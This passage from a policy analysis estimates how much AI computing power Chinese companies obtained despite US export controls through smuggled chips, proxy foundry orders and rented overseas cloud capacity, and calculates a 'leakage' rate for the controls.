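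The detection rate is the weakest number in the calculation. Epoch AI uses a median of about 25% and a range of 10–80%, although a footnote gives the upper end as 60%. It based the median partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). Epoch AI sensibly chose a higher rate than for some other illicit trades, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. But the rate is borrowed from other crimes. It also changes with time, because cases from 2025 may remain under investigation for years before they become public.

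Applying one detection rate to every case is also questionable, because a scheme worth billions of dollars is probably easier to discover than a student with six chips. In an extreme case where Supermicro and Megaspeed were the only very large diversions and investigators had found a quarter of the rest, the total would be only about 225,000 H100e. A few undiscovered schemes of similar size would bring it back above 600,000.

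### Estimating smuggling from the resale side

The other estimate uses journalists' reports on the Chinese market for restricted chips. In July 2024 *The Wall Street Journal* reported more than 70 distributors, and a month later *The New York Times* counted nearly 100 shops claiming to sell the chips. Researchers can multiply the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells.

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, developed this method for 2024, and Epoch AI adapted it. The 2024 estimate uses a range of 38 to 150 sellers, each handling 204 to 12,000 chips. Multiplying the low ends gives about 8,000 chips, and multiplying the high ends gives 1.8 million. The midpoints on a logarithmic scale, about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each, give 120,000. Epoch AI allowed for larger sellers between April and July 2025, when the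 H20 controls had cut off legal supply. It also raised the total to include chips that companies import for themselves, assuming that about 82% pass through brokers.

This side of the estimate has a median of about 700,000 H100e and a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The range is wide mainly because a few very large sellers could account for most of the trade, and journalists can count sellers more easily than they can learn how much each one sells.

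Estimating the number of smuggled chips from their dollar value depends on which price that value reflects, since Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. The *Financial Times* reported that more than $1 billion of restricted chips had entered China during the H20 ban. Epoch AI treats this as a resale value and converts it into about 24,000 chips. At the value per chip in the Supermicro case, which uses the manufacturer's price, $1 billion would be about 32,000 chips, so confusing the two prices would overstate the number by a third.

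### How much the detection rate matters

Epoch AI averaged the two sides, giving more weight to the export side because court documents support some of its figures. Its median estimate was 660,000 H100 equivalents smuggled, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the median, smuggled chips would make up about a third of the compute in China. At the upper end, they would exceed legal imports and Chinese-made chips combined.

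The table shows how the simplified calculation changes with the detection rate. The last column assumes weights of 60% for the export side and 40% for the resale side, and a fixed resale estimate of 700,000.

| Detection rate | Export side (H100e) | Both sides combined (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,530,000 | 1,200,000 |
| 25% | 610,000 | 650,000 |
| 50% | 310,000 | 460,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 | 390,000 |

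When the detection rate changes eightfold, the combined figure changes only about threefold, because the resale estimate does not depend on the detection rate. At a detection rate of 80%, the export-side figure is lower than the 282,000 H100e in the known cases, since many of those allegations may be wrong or overstated. The true figure could therefore be lower than the known total, although Epoch AI thinks it is almost certainly higher.

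The published range is probably too narrow. Averaging random draws from two estimates narrows the range because their errors partly cancel, but this is valid only if the errors are unrelated. Both estimates rely on some of the same cases, and some of the chips that the *Financial Times* traced to Chinese dealers may be the ones that prosecutors say left Supermicro.

### Why the published estimates differ

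In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimated smuggled compute at 452,000 H100e, about a third below Epoch AI's median. It added its own simulation for 2025 to the CNAS figure for 2024. The table shows medians and uses Epoch AI's conversions of the CNAS figures.

| Estimate | Chips, 2024 | H100e, 2024 | Chips, 2025 | H100e, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
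| CNAS | 136,000 | 103,000 | none | none |
| ChinaTalk | uses CNAS | 140,000 | 216,000 | 312,000 |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 | 159,000 | 280,000 | 480,000 |

Slightly over half of the gap comes from the number of chips, since Epoch AI's total is 23% higher, and the rest comes from the type of chip. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, which is about 2.5 times as fast as the H100. Court documents and reports of Chinese sales support a large Blackwell share, so Epoch AI's conversion is probably better.

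ChinaTalk also counted each of the 140,000 chips from the CNAS estimate as one H100e, although CNAS assumed that about a third were older and slower A100s. Using Epoch AI's conversion for 2024 would lower the ChinaTalk total to about 415,000. ChinaTalk calculated its 90% range, 193,500 to 1,345,000, by adding the low ends for the two years and then the high ends. That is correct only if an overestimate in one year always comes with an overestimate in the other, so the range is probably wider than the yearly estimates justify.

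The three estimates broadly agree, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk's estimate builds directly on the CNAS one, and Epoch AI's resale model uses many of the same assumptions. The estimates are also highly sensitive to individual cases. The Supermicro indictment alone raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 by 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

None of the estimates covers 2026. The United States has since relaxed its policy on H200 exports, which could reduce demand for smuggled chips, and investigators have disrupted several large operations. The joint statement on Megaspeed reports 17 defendants in six semiconductor smuggling investigations under the current administration. These figures measure enforcement, so they could rise whether smuggling was growing or shrinking.

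Smuggled chips may also be less useful than their peak speed suggests. ChinaTalk notes that Nvidia would not service large clusters built from them, and that outsiders don't know how well other engineers can repair them. It is therefore unknown how much to discount their computing power.

### Chips made through another company's foundry account

A restricted company can also have chips made under another company's name, which is called proxy fabrication. Most chip designers own no factories and send their designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips to order. The largest is TSMC in Taiwan. Since 2020, BIS has barred foundries that use American technology from making chips for Huawei without a licence. A foundry knows who placed an order, but it may not know who will receive the chips.

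In October 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights, which takes chips apart to study them, found a TSMC-made die (the piece of silicon that does the calculations) in one of Huawei's Ascend AI processors. TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei in 2020. Press reports traced the die to orders from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which denied doing business with Huawei. BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025.

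The quantities may be as large as those in the smuggling cases. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that, according to unnamed government officials, TSMC had made more than 2 million of these dies. ChinaTalk's figures for Huawei's chips imply between 0.34 and 0.38 H100e per die, so 2 million dies would be worth roughly 670,000 to 770,000 H100e if Huawei turned them all into working processors. That is about the same as Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggled chips.

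Estimates of China's compute can easily put these chips in the wrong category. ChinaTalk counts about 700,000 H100e of Huawei processors as domestically made, and those processors contain about 1.9 million dies. If the officials' figure is right, TSMC could have made nearly all of those dies. A regulator might then think Chinese factories produced compute that came from a foundry within reach of US rules.

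In January 2025 BIS told foundries to presume that advanced chips fall under the controls unless a trusted designer or packaging company vouches for them, and it changed the foundry rules again in November 2026. Such checks are more practical at foundries than at distributors, because very few companies can make chips this advanced and they have the design before production starts.

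## Computing power rented from clouds and offshore clusters

A Chinese developer can use chips without possessing them by renting them in Malaysia or Japan. US export rules developed around the movement of goods, so until recently they mostly controlled possession rather than use. Rental may now be the largest single source of compute for Chinese companies, and the data on it are poorer than for any other source.

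### Three rental arrangements

The largest deals are for whole offshore clusters. A cloud company or property developer builds a data centre abroad, fills it with chips and commits all or most of it to one customer for years. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, has such a deal with Oracle in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. The cluster's owner knows who the customer is, and the chip maker can find out by asking before it ships the chips.

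A Chinese company can also help pay for a data centre that someone else owns. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), a Reuters report, cites Singapore filings showing that an Alibaba subsidiary provided finance to Speedmatrix, a Malaysian company linked to Megaspeed. The filings don't show that Alibaba used any of Speedmatrix's chips. But when a tenant also lends to the data centre's owner, it is harder to tell whether the tenant is renting the chips or controlling them.

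In ordinary cloud rental, many customers share a provider's data centres and pay by the hour or reserve capacity for longer. The provider meters each customer's use for billing. According to Heim and Egan, in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*, these records also let providers monitor and limit how much compute each customer gets, but identifying the end user takes proper identity checks. *Governing Through the Cloud* adds that providers could usually tell a large training run from other work without reading confidential data. Most providers say they don't monitor what their customers run, partly to protect privacy.

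In resale, a smaller provider leases capacity from a larger one and rents it to its own customers. Suppose a reseller in Singapore leases 20,000 H100e and three Chinese-headquartered companies use 12,000 of them. The larger provider's records show one Singaporean customer using 20,000. Only the reseller can identify the three companies, and it loses business if it turns them away.

| Arrangement | Who can identify the end user | Who can measure the use |
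|---|---|---|
| Offshore cluster for one customer | The owner and operator; the chip maker, if it asks | The operator |
| Ordinary cloud rental | The provider, if it checks who is behind the account | The provider |
| Resale | The reseller, if it checks; the larger provider sees only the reseller | The larger provider for the total, the reseller for each customer |

Even a careful provider sees only what a customer rents from it, so a developer that rents from five companies may look like a medium-sized customer to each of them.

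### Why rental was lawful before November 2026

In 2024, a Malaysian company could buy H100s, install them in Johor and rent them to a developer in Shanghai without a US export licence. BIS did not require a licence for sales to Malaysia, and the ultimate-parent test did not apply because the company that bought and owned the chips was Malaysian. The rules did not cover the rental because they controlled chips, and the developer received only computing power.

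Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, concluded that such rentals were legal. BIS could have restricted some of them by attaching conditions to chip export licences, but Tan writes that it had not historically done so. It also could not attach conditions to sales that didn't need a licence. The H200 policy of January 2026, published in the Federal Register, does include a condition of this kind. It requires the buyer to screen its own customers and keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

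BIS had even less power over data centres inside the United States. Nvidia is not exporting when it sells chips to a company operating there, even a foreign company's subsidiary, and no chip leaves the country when a customer in China logs in. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably do rent computing power in the United States but prefer other countries, where US agencies find it harder to collect intelligence on them. There is little public evidence either way.

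The law was less clear on clusters built for a single Chinese customer. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, repeated that exporters need a licence when advanced chips are "for" an entity headquartered in China, wherever that entity is. Chips bought to fill ByteDance's cluster are arguably for ByteDance, whoever owns them. But the guidance also allowed bona fide data-centre operators to keep using their chips until further notice, so existing arrangements continued. Since 19 November, overseas data centres have needed a licence to supply large amounts of compute to customers headquartered in China.

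### How much compute Chinese companies rent

No public register records rentals. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their compute served Chinese-headquartered companies, and none would give a figure. It therefore built its estimate project by project, using a Monte Carlo simulation like the one for smuggled chips. The inputs were:

- a range of possible sizes for the clusters that Chinese companies have had built abroad, with the ByteDance–Oracle cluster in Johor as the biggest variable;
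- ranges for projects by Tencent and Alibaba across Southeast Asia;
- a narrow range for the few sites where the number of chips is known;
- ranges for rentals in American, European and other Asian data centres, based on tender documents and press reports;
- a multiplier for rentals that nobody has discovered.

The median estimate for rented computing power was 1,026,000 H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. At the median, rentals would be 36% of the 2.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk estimates for China in total. That is more than Chinese-made chips (904,000) and over twice the estimate for smuggled chips (452,000). Nobody can check the multiplier for undiscovered rentals or the detection rate in the smuggling estimates.

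King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives a much wider range, from 670,000 to about 9 million H100e. The upper figure starts from Epoch AI's data on chip sales, and King removes the chips that Chinese customers could not be renting:

1. Chip companies sold about 20 million H100e between 2022 and the end of 2025.
2. Leaving out sales to China and to companies that don't provide cloud services gives about 16 million.
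3. Leaving out the compute that cloud companies have set aside for the leading American AI developers gives about 11 million.
4. Sorting through the smaller buyers, whom Epoch AI groups as "Other", brings the figure down to about 9 million.

The result is the capacity that cloud companies could offer to all customers. It would equal Chinese use only if no one outside China rented an AI chip. King's lower figure is about 7% of the 9 million, ChinaTalk's median is 11% and the top of ChinaTalk's range is 20%.

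The lower figure, 670,000, comes from rentals that journalists and other researchers have reported. King thinks the true number is probably close to it if those reports are accurate. It seems more like a floor, because unreported deals could only add to it, although some reported deals may include chips that aren't yet running. King also notes that ChinaTalk arrived at a similar number, but this is only modest support because both estimates relied on press reports, probably many of the same ones.

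King calculates that a million rented H100e would raise China's compute by at least 80%, which implies that China has at most 1.25 million H100e. ChinaTalk's own count of the chips inside China is 1.8 million H100e, which makes the increase 56%. The figure of one million rented H100e is safer to quote than either percentage.

### A check from the demand side

A second ChinaTalk article, by a different author, estimated how much compute China's AI industry needs and compared the answer with the supply count. The two authors did not share their numbers until both had finished. The calculation has four steps:

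1. Chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, surveillance and other running services need about 237,000 H100e working continuously. If the chips deployed for them are busy 55% of the time, that takes about 431,000 H100e.
2. Training takes about 298 million H100e-hours a year. The main reference point is the 2.8 million chip-hours that the Chinese company DeepSeek reported for its V3 model, which the author raised by half to allow for under-reporting.
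3. A training cluster works for about four months a year at 80% utilisation, or 2,336 hours, so training needs about 128,000 H100e. Together with running services, that makes about 558,000.
4. Only about 20% of all the chips China has acquired are in use at any time, because others are in transit, newly installed or in reserve. Dividing 558,000 by 20% gives 2.8 million.

That is almost exactly the supply-side total, but the match depends on the 20% figure, and the author considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible. The table shows how much is left for rental after subtracting the 1.8 million H100e that are inside China according to the supply count.

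| Share of all chips in use | Total compute implied (H100e) | Left for rental (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6 million | 3.8 million |
| 20% | 2.8 million | 1.0 million |
| 30% | 1.9 million | under 0.1 million |

The check is therefore consistent with almost no rental and with nearly four times ChinaTalk's median.

Applying 20% to rented chips raises a further problem. Averaged over a year, the training work in step 2 keeps about 34,000 H100e busy and running services keeps another 237,000 busy, for a total of 271,000. A stock of 2.8 million would then be less than 10% busy. That might be true of chips that a company has bought but not yet installed, but customers have little reason to keep renting chips they hardly use. If the 1.03 million rented H100e were busy even half the time, they alone would do nearly twice the work included in the demand estimate. Either the demand estimate misses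 a good deal of work, as its author suspects it may, or the rental estimate is too high or includes capacity that is not yet running.

### The documented cases

INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train AI systems for finance and science, according to a November 2025 *Wall Street Journal* report that Tan describes. At about 2.5 H100e per chip, the cluster was equivalent to roughly 5,750 H100s.

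Tan writes that this is enough to adapt a leading model but orders of magnitude too little to train a new one. That is right for the leading models of 2026, but the cluster could have supplied the chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for V3, a strong model when it came out in December 2024, in about 20 days.

Tencent signed a larger contract in December 2025, agreeing to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, Blackwell chips with the computing power of about 37,500 H100s. That is $80,000 per chip. The servers in the Supermicro indictment cost about $31,000 per chip, so Tencent seems to be paying for long-term use of the chips, along with the power, buildings and staff to run them.

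These two deals add up to about 43,000 H100e, or 6% of King's lower figure. Most of the rest must come from larger clusters, and ByteDance's are the most important. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, describes ByteDance as Oracle's largest customer. Their largest joint cluster, in Southeast Asia, may eventually reach the equivalent of 250,000 B300s, another Blackwell chip. That would equal roughly 600,000 H100e, about the same as the bottom of ChinaTalk's range for all rented compute. *The Wall Street Journal* has also reported on a ByteDance project with Nvidia through Aolani Cloud. Knowing the true size of ByteDance's clusters would reduce the uncertainty more than finding more cases like INF Tech.

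ByteDance's case also shows why not all rented compute counts as leakage. TikTok has users worldwide, so ByteDance would run large data centres outside China even if it could buy any chip at home. Only the compute it rents because of the controls is leakage.

### How good a substitute rented compute is

Latency, the delay in sending data over a distance, probably does not prevent Chinese companies from using overseas data centres for large training runs. ChinaTalk argues that it probably does, but a reader replied beneath the article that the delay is no barrier. During training, the chips in a cluster constantly exchange data with one another over short links. The developer can send the training data in advance and then only needs to check on progress. Tan also reports that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Latency would matter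 more if a developer split one run between distant data centres.

The same reader thought that China's restrictions on sending user data abroad were the bigger obstacle. This seems plausible, though the restrictions affect some kinds of work more than others. A developer can train on public text in Malaysia and serve foreign customers from there without exporting personal data from China. Training on Chinese users' conversations, or answering their questions from abroad, is harder to do lawfully. Rented compute is therefore a better substitute for chips in China when used for training than when used to serve the home market.

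Some customers can't use rented computing power. Tan notes that autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield systems need chips on site. Companies doing sensitive work may also avoid American providers, because US law allows the government to collect information about foreigners abroad from those providers.

Rented chips are better than the alternatives in other respects. Overseas data centres can offer Blackwell chips, which Chinese companies may not buy. The provider also keeps rented chips running, whereas smuggled chips come without Nvidia's support. King also notes that H200 licences reportedly cap purchases at 75,000 chips per customer, while rental had no cap.

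Contracts for capacity in Southeast Asia often last five to seven years, according to Tan. A customer with a five-year reservation can plan almost as if it owned the chips, but it is also tied to hardware that newer generations will overtake. The contract also doesn't protect it from changes in US rules. Chips in a Beijing data centre would keep working after such a change, but a provider in Malaysia that needs more American chips would have a strong reason to drop the customer. If there were, hypothetically, a 20% chance at the end of each year that the customer lost access for good, it could expect about 3.4 years of compute from a five-year contract, or about two-thirds of what it reserved.

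Tan sees this exposure as an advantage for the United States, which could quickly cut off rented compute if China's AI development became more threatening. But the United States can use this threat only once, because Chinese companies would then focus on chips that nobody could switch off.

Renting compute had not ended China's shortage by the spring of 2026. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* describes shortages as holding back Chinese AI companies and cites an estimate that OpenAI alone had about as much compute as the whole Chinese AI industry. Shortages are only weak evidence about leakage, because American developers complain of them too. The comparison with OpenAI is stronger evidence, though it depends on how much rented compute the estimate included for China.

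This suggests that the discount on inferior compute described earlier should be a multiplier close to 1 for training on public data while a contract lasts. Work that involves Chinese users' data needs a lower multiplier. The risk of a cut-off is better handled separately because it affects how long the customer has the compute, not how much work each chip does.

### The review and the rush for capacity in 2026

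In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that scored close to the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models on benchmarks. A senior White House official then alleged that Moonshot had illegally acquired Nvidia's most advanced chips and had also used such chips remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. A few days later the enforcement arm of BIS began to review how Chinese AI companies access Nvidia chips abroad, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg reporting.

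The officials were compiling two lists, one of countries whose black markets send restricted chips to China and one of countries where Chinese companies use the chips remotely. The second list was unusual work for an enforcement office because remote use was legal at the time. Stanciuc also reports doubts that BIS had any power over cloud contracts.

Stanciuc treats Kimi K3 as proof that Chinese companies can legally access advanced chips. The model's quality is poor evidence for that, because an efficient training method, smuggled chips or a rented cluster could each lead to the same benchmark score. Contracts and providers' usage records would be direct evidence of which chips trained the model, where they were and how many it took, but the US government had no general right to see them.

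By November Chinese companies expected tighter rules. AsiaOne reported on 12 November that a major Chinese cloud provider had discussed securing Nvidia capacity overseas, and that other companies had asked data-centre operators about reserving it. Smaller AI developers were considering approaching providers in Southeast Asia. The immediate cause was the companies' fear that the scandal over Jensen Huang and Alice Huang would help the Remote Access Security Act, a bill on cloud access, pass the Senate. The report relies on three unnamed people and gives no quantities, so it is good evidence of the companies' intentions but not of how much capacity they rented.

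Traders in China were stockpiling restricted chips at the same time because they feared a crackdown on smuggling. Both kinds of stockpiling distort any comparison of rentals before and after the new rule. Suppose, with invented figures, that Chinese companies normally rent 1 million H100e, that they reserved another 150,000 in early November, and that rentals fall to 900,000 by the spring. A comparison starting in mid-November would suggest that the rule cut rentals by 250,000 H100e, although they fell only 100,000 below the normal level.

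## A worked estimate of leakage from the US chip controls

The end of 2025 is a good date for calculating how much the US chip controls have leaked. ChinaTalk has estimated China's compute for that date by channel. The date also falls before the stockpiling of November 2026 and before Washington began to consider H200 sales case by case.

### China's compute by channel

| Channel | H100e | Range | Share of total |
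|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases of foreign chips | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | 16% |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 32% |
| Rented compute | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 36% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

ChinaTalk is most confident in its estimate of legal purchases, because the sellers are listed companies that report their revenue. Only about 63,000 H100e of these purchases predate the October 2022 controls, almost all of them Nvidia A100s. The other 400,000 came from chips that Nvidia and AMD designed to comply with the limits in force at the time. These included nearly 1.5 million H20s, which add only 224,000 H100e because an H20 has about 15% of the peak speed of an H200. Huawei accounts for about 700,000 H100e of the Chinese-made chips, and nine smaller companies account for the rest.

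The chips inside China add up to 1.8 million H100e, or 9% of a world stock of about 20 million. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs records, estimates that about 10% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China, including Chinese-made chips. Epoch AI also estimates that Chinese companies own just over 5%, but that figure leaves out smuggled chips and chips from Chinese makers other than Huawei. Removing the same items from ChinaTalk's count gives 5.8%.

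A reader of ChinaTalk's article also pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops (thousand trillion operations a second) at the end of 2025. That equals 1.6 million H100e if the figure refers to 16-bit operations, or 0.8 million if it refers to 8-bit ones. None of these checks covers rented compute.

### How much foreign compute China would have had

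The calculation also needs a baseline, the foreign compute that Chinese companies would have had at the end of 2025 without the controls. Nvidia's revenue is the best starting point. Nvidia said in November 2023 that China and other areas under the controls had accounted for about a quarter of its data-centre revenue (Fortune, 2023). By February 2024, China's share was in the mid-single digits (Fortune, 2024). The drop followed stricter rules introduced in October 2023. In the year before those rules, Nvidia could still sell China the A800 and H800, which were nearly as fast as the chips they replaced.

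A quarter of Nvidia's sales is about 20% of the world's compute. The world stock of 20 million H100e includes almost 4 million from Google's own TPUs, which Chinese companies were never going to buy, and a quarter of the remaining 16 million is 4 million. Subtracting Amazon's in-house chips as well would lower the share a little further. The world total would probably have been much the same without the controls, since the Institute for Progress describes the supply of AI chips as inelastic. Extra chips for China would mostly have come out of other customers' orders.

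China might also have lost share even without the controls, because American companies increased their spending so quickly in 2024 and 2025. Brookings notes that Chinese developers are short of capital as well as chips. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. But Chinese companies set their budgets when they could not buy the best chips, so those budgets understate what they would have spent without the controls.

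Cost gives a rough test of whether a baseline is plausible. A baseline of 4 million H100e is about 3.5 million more than China legally bought. Epoch AI's figures imply a manufacturer's price of about $15,300 per H100e in the Megaspeed case, $17,700 in the Supermicro case and $25,000 in three smaller ones. At those prices, the extra chips would have cost between $54 billion and $89 billion over three years. A Goldman Sachs forecast cited in the Pinsker Centre's *The U.S. Can Win the AI Race* put investment by Chinese cloud companies at $70 billion in 2025 alone. Much of that goes on buildings, power and ordinary servers, but a baseline of 4 million still looks affordable. A baseline of 5 million would raise that cost to as much as $114 billion and would have required almost a third of all compute other than the TPUs Google owned.

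The baseline is still an assumption. The estimates below use 3, 4 and 5 million H100e, and the evidence favours the lower two.

### The leakage rate

Let B be the baseline, P the legal purchases, S the smuggled chips and R the rented compute. If all of B would have been purchases, and if the controls caused all the smuggling and rental, the leakage rate is

L = (S + R) / (B − P)

Smuggling breaks a rule that covers the chips, but it counts as leakage along with rental because the compute reaches the same users. With a baseline of 4 million H100e, the controls cut legal purchases by 3.54 million, and users regained 1.48 million through rental and smuggling. Leakage is therefore 42%, with rental contributing 29 percentage points and smuggling 13.

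| Baseline (H100e) | Share of world stock | Leakage, ChinaTalk's smuggling figure | Leakage, Epoch AI's smuggling figure | Net loss of foreign compute (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 15% | 58% | 66% | 1.1 million (35%) |
| 4 million | 20% | 42% | 48% | 2.1 million (52%) |
| 5 million | 25% | 33% | 37% | 3.1 million (61%) |

The net loss in the last column uses ChinaTalk's smuggling figure. Using Epoch AI's median of 660,000 H100e instead would make the loss about 0.2 million smaller in every row.

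Trade statistics offer some independent support for smuggling on this scale. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At the Supermicro price, $3 billion is about 170,000 H100e, so this one route would account for a quarter of Epoch AI's median. The method doesn't require guessing how many smugglers the police catch. But it can't separate AI servers from ordinary ones, and some of the chips probably also appear in the court cases.

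The table treats the A800, H800 and H20 as legal purchases. They could also count as leakage, since Nvidia designed them to escape the rule. Moving their 400,000 H100e into the numerator raises the middle estimate from 42% to 48%. It does not change the net loss, because the compute is the same either way.

### Rental that would have happened anyway, and chips the controls brought about

The 42% assumes that no Chinese company would have rented foreign compute without the controls. That is too strong, since ByteDance at least would have needed capacity abroad for TikTok. Suppose Chinese companies would have rented 500,000 H100e anyway, about half of what they actually rented. Those 500,000 then count neither as leakage nor as lost purchases, because the companies would have rented them even without the controls. The leakage rate falls to 978,000/3,040,000, or 32%.

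Chinese-made chips have the opposite effect on the estimate, because some were made only because of the controls. Jensen Huang has said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market went from 95% to zero, as quoted in SlashGear's *Nvidia's Market Share Plummeted In China*. If foreign makers had supplied 4 million H100e and kept 95% of the market, Chinese makers would have supplied only about 210,000. The controls would then have caused about 700,000 of the 904,000 Chinese-made H100e, and leakage would be 62%.

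That is closer to an upper bound than a best guess, because Huang was arguing against the controls and Beijing has its own reasons for promoting Chinese chips. After Washington allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, China restricted the imports, according to Epoch AI. If half of the Chinese-made chips exist because of the controls, leakage is 55%. Applying both corrections at about half gives 47%, which is close to the uncorrected figure only because two uncertain adjustments happen to offset each other.

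### High leakage with a large net reduction

With a baseline of 4 million, the controls cut legal purchases by almost 90%. Of the lost purchases, 42% came back, which left Chinese companies with about half the foreign compute they would otherwise have had.

Leakage would be 100%, meaning the controls had achieved nothing, if the baseline were 1.94 million H100e, the foreign compute that Chinese companies actually had. Anyone who thinks the controls didn't reduce that quantity must believe either that China would have held less than 10% of the world's compute in foreign chips without them, or that the rental and smuggling figures are far too low. The second is more plausible than the first, which is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's earlier sales.

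The size of the reduction also depends on what the compute is for. ChinaTalk describes the H20 as arguably better than the H100 at serving users, because it has a lot of fast memory relative to its processing speed. If each H20 counted as one H100 for that purpose, legal purchases would be 1.73 million, leakage would rise to 65% and the net loss would shrink from 2.1 million to 0.8 million. The controls may have limited Chinese companies' ability to serve users much less than their ability to train models.

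Training large models takes many fast chips connected by fast links, and weak chips are a poor substitute even in large numbers. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* illustrates this with two imaginary countries that each have 2 million H100e, one with 1.55 million chips and the other with about 7 million weaker ones. Only the first can train the next generation of leading models. If H20s are useless for training, the leakage rate barely changes, at 39%, but about 86% of the foreign compute that Chinese companies could train on came from smuggled and rented chips, two channels that the controls did not close.

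### What the 2026 forecasts imply

The channels have changed a good deal since the end of 2025. The table compares the stock at that time with what analysts expected each channel to add in 2026.

| Channel | Stock at end of 2025 (H100e) | Expected addition in 2026 (H100e) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases | 460,000 | 250,000 | H200s made for China by the spring |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | about 620,000 | $11 billion of trade, at the Supermicro price |
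| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 880,000 | Huawei only |
| Rented compute | 1,026,000 | no forecast | |

The legal figure, from the Institute for Progress, counts chips produced, and Chinese customers may not have received all of them. The smuggling figure is the roughest. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a SemiAnalysis article, identifies at least $11 billion of suspicious server trade in public statistics for 2026. It infers from average prices of $350,000 to $450,000 per server that the servers contain AI chips. Licensed H200 servers could also fetch high prices, so part of this trade may be legal. The article estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that have reached China total more than 1.5 gigawatts. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, as in xAI's Colossus, that is about a million chips, which roughly matches Epoch AI's median for 2025 plus another 620,000.

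Huawei's output is better documented. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia to make 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so the totals in H100e are 880,000 for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data. Epoch AI's breakdown by model implies that about 370,000 of the 880,000 H100e use foreign memory that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled. Counting these chips as home-made leaves out a channel that the controls on components were supposed to close.

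If rental did not grow, these additions would bring China's total to about 4.6 million H100e. ChinaTalk calculated that China would need about 5 million by the end of 2026 if its use of AI models doubled, and 11 million if use grew fivefold, the recent worldwide rate. The known channels could therefore nearly support ChinaTalk's slowest-growth scenario.

World supply is growing faster than any of these channels. Nvidia's 23 million H100e in 2026 exceed the whole stock at the end of 2025. If China's baseline share stayed at 20%, its baseline at the end of 2026 would be at least 8.6 million H100e. With the additions in the table and no change in rental, leakage would fall from 42% to 27%, even though the leaked compute would grow by 40%. If China's baseline share of the 2026 supply were only 10%, leakage would be 38%. For leakage to stay at 42% with a 20% baseline share, rental would have to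 more than double, to 2.2 million H100e.

Rental could well have grown that much by the autumn, given the size of ByteDance's planned clusters, but it is unlikely to keep doing so. In addition to the rule on remote access, BIS now requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers, as Morrison Foerster explains. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia has told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries and that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips.

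### The number that would narrow the range most

The table shows how far each uncertain quantity moves the 42% estimate when the others stay fixed.

| Quantity | Range (H100e) | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3–5 million | 58% down to 33% |
| Smuggled chips, Epoch AI's range | 290,000–1.6 million | 37% to 74% |
| Rented compute, ChinaTalk's range | 600,000–1.8 million | 30% to 64% |
| Rental that would have happened anyway | 0–500,000 | 42% down to 32% |
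| Chinese-made chips that the controls caused | 0–700,000 | 42% to 62% |

The smuggling estimate has the widest range. Smugglers don't publish records, so better estimates will have to come slowly from court cases and trade data. Nobody will ever observe the baseline. The rented total could be measured from existing records, because cloud providers already meter and bill for every hour.

The rental figure is also the one most likely to be badly wrong. King could not rule out any amount below about 9 million H100e, and with a 4 million baseline, rental of 3.1 million, about a third of that ceiling, would put leakage at 100%. The most useful missing number is therefore the compute that Chinese-headquartered companies were renting from all providers on a single date. If providers also reported when each contract began and where the customer's users were, an analyst could estimate how much of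 the rental would have happened without the controls.

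## Choosing what a compute rule covers

Rental was the largest channel at the end of 2025, when US rules left it mostly unrestricted. The interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers much of it. Officials had to decide whether to control possession or use, whether to base coverage on a chip's location or on who owns its user, which countries to list, how much compute to ignore and whom to exempt, and each of these decisions leaves a gap.

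The Bureau of Industry and Security divides the rule into four parts:

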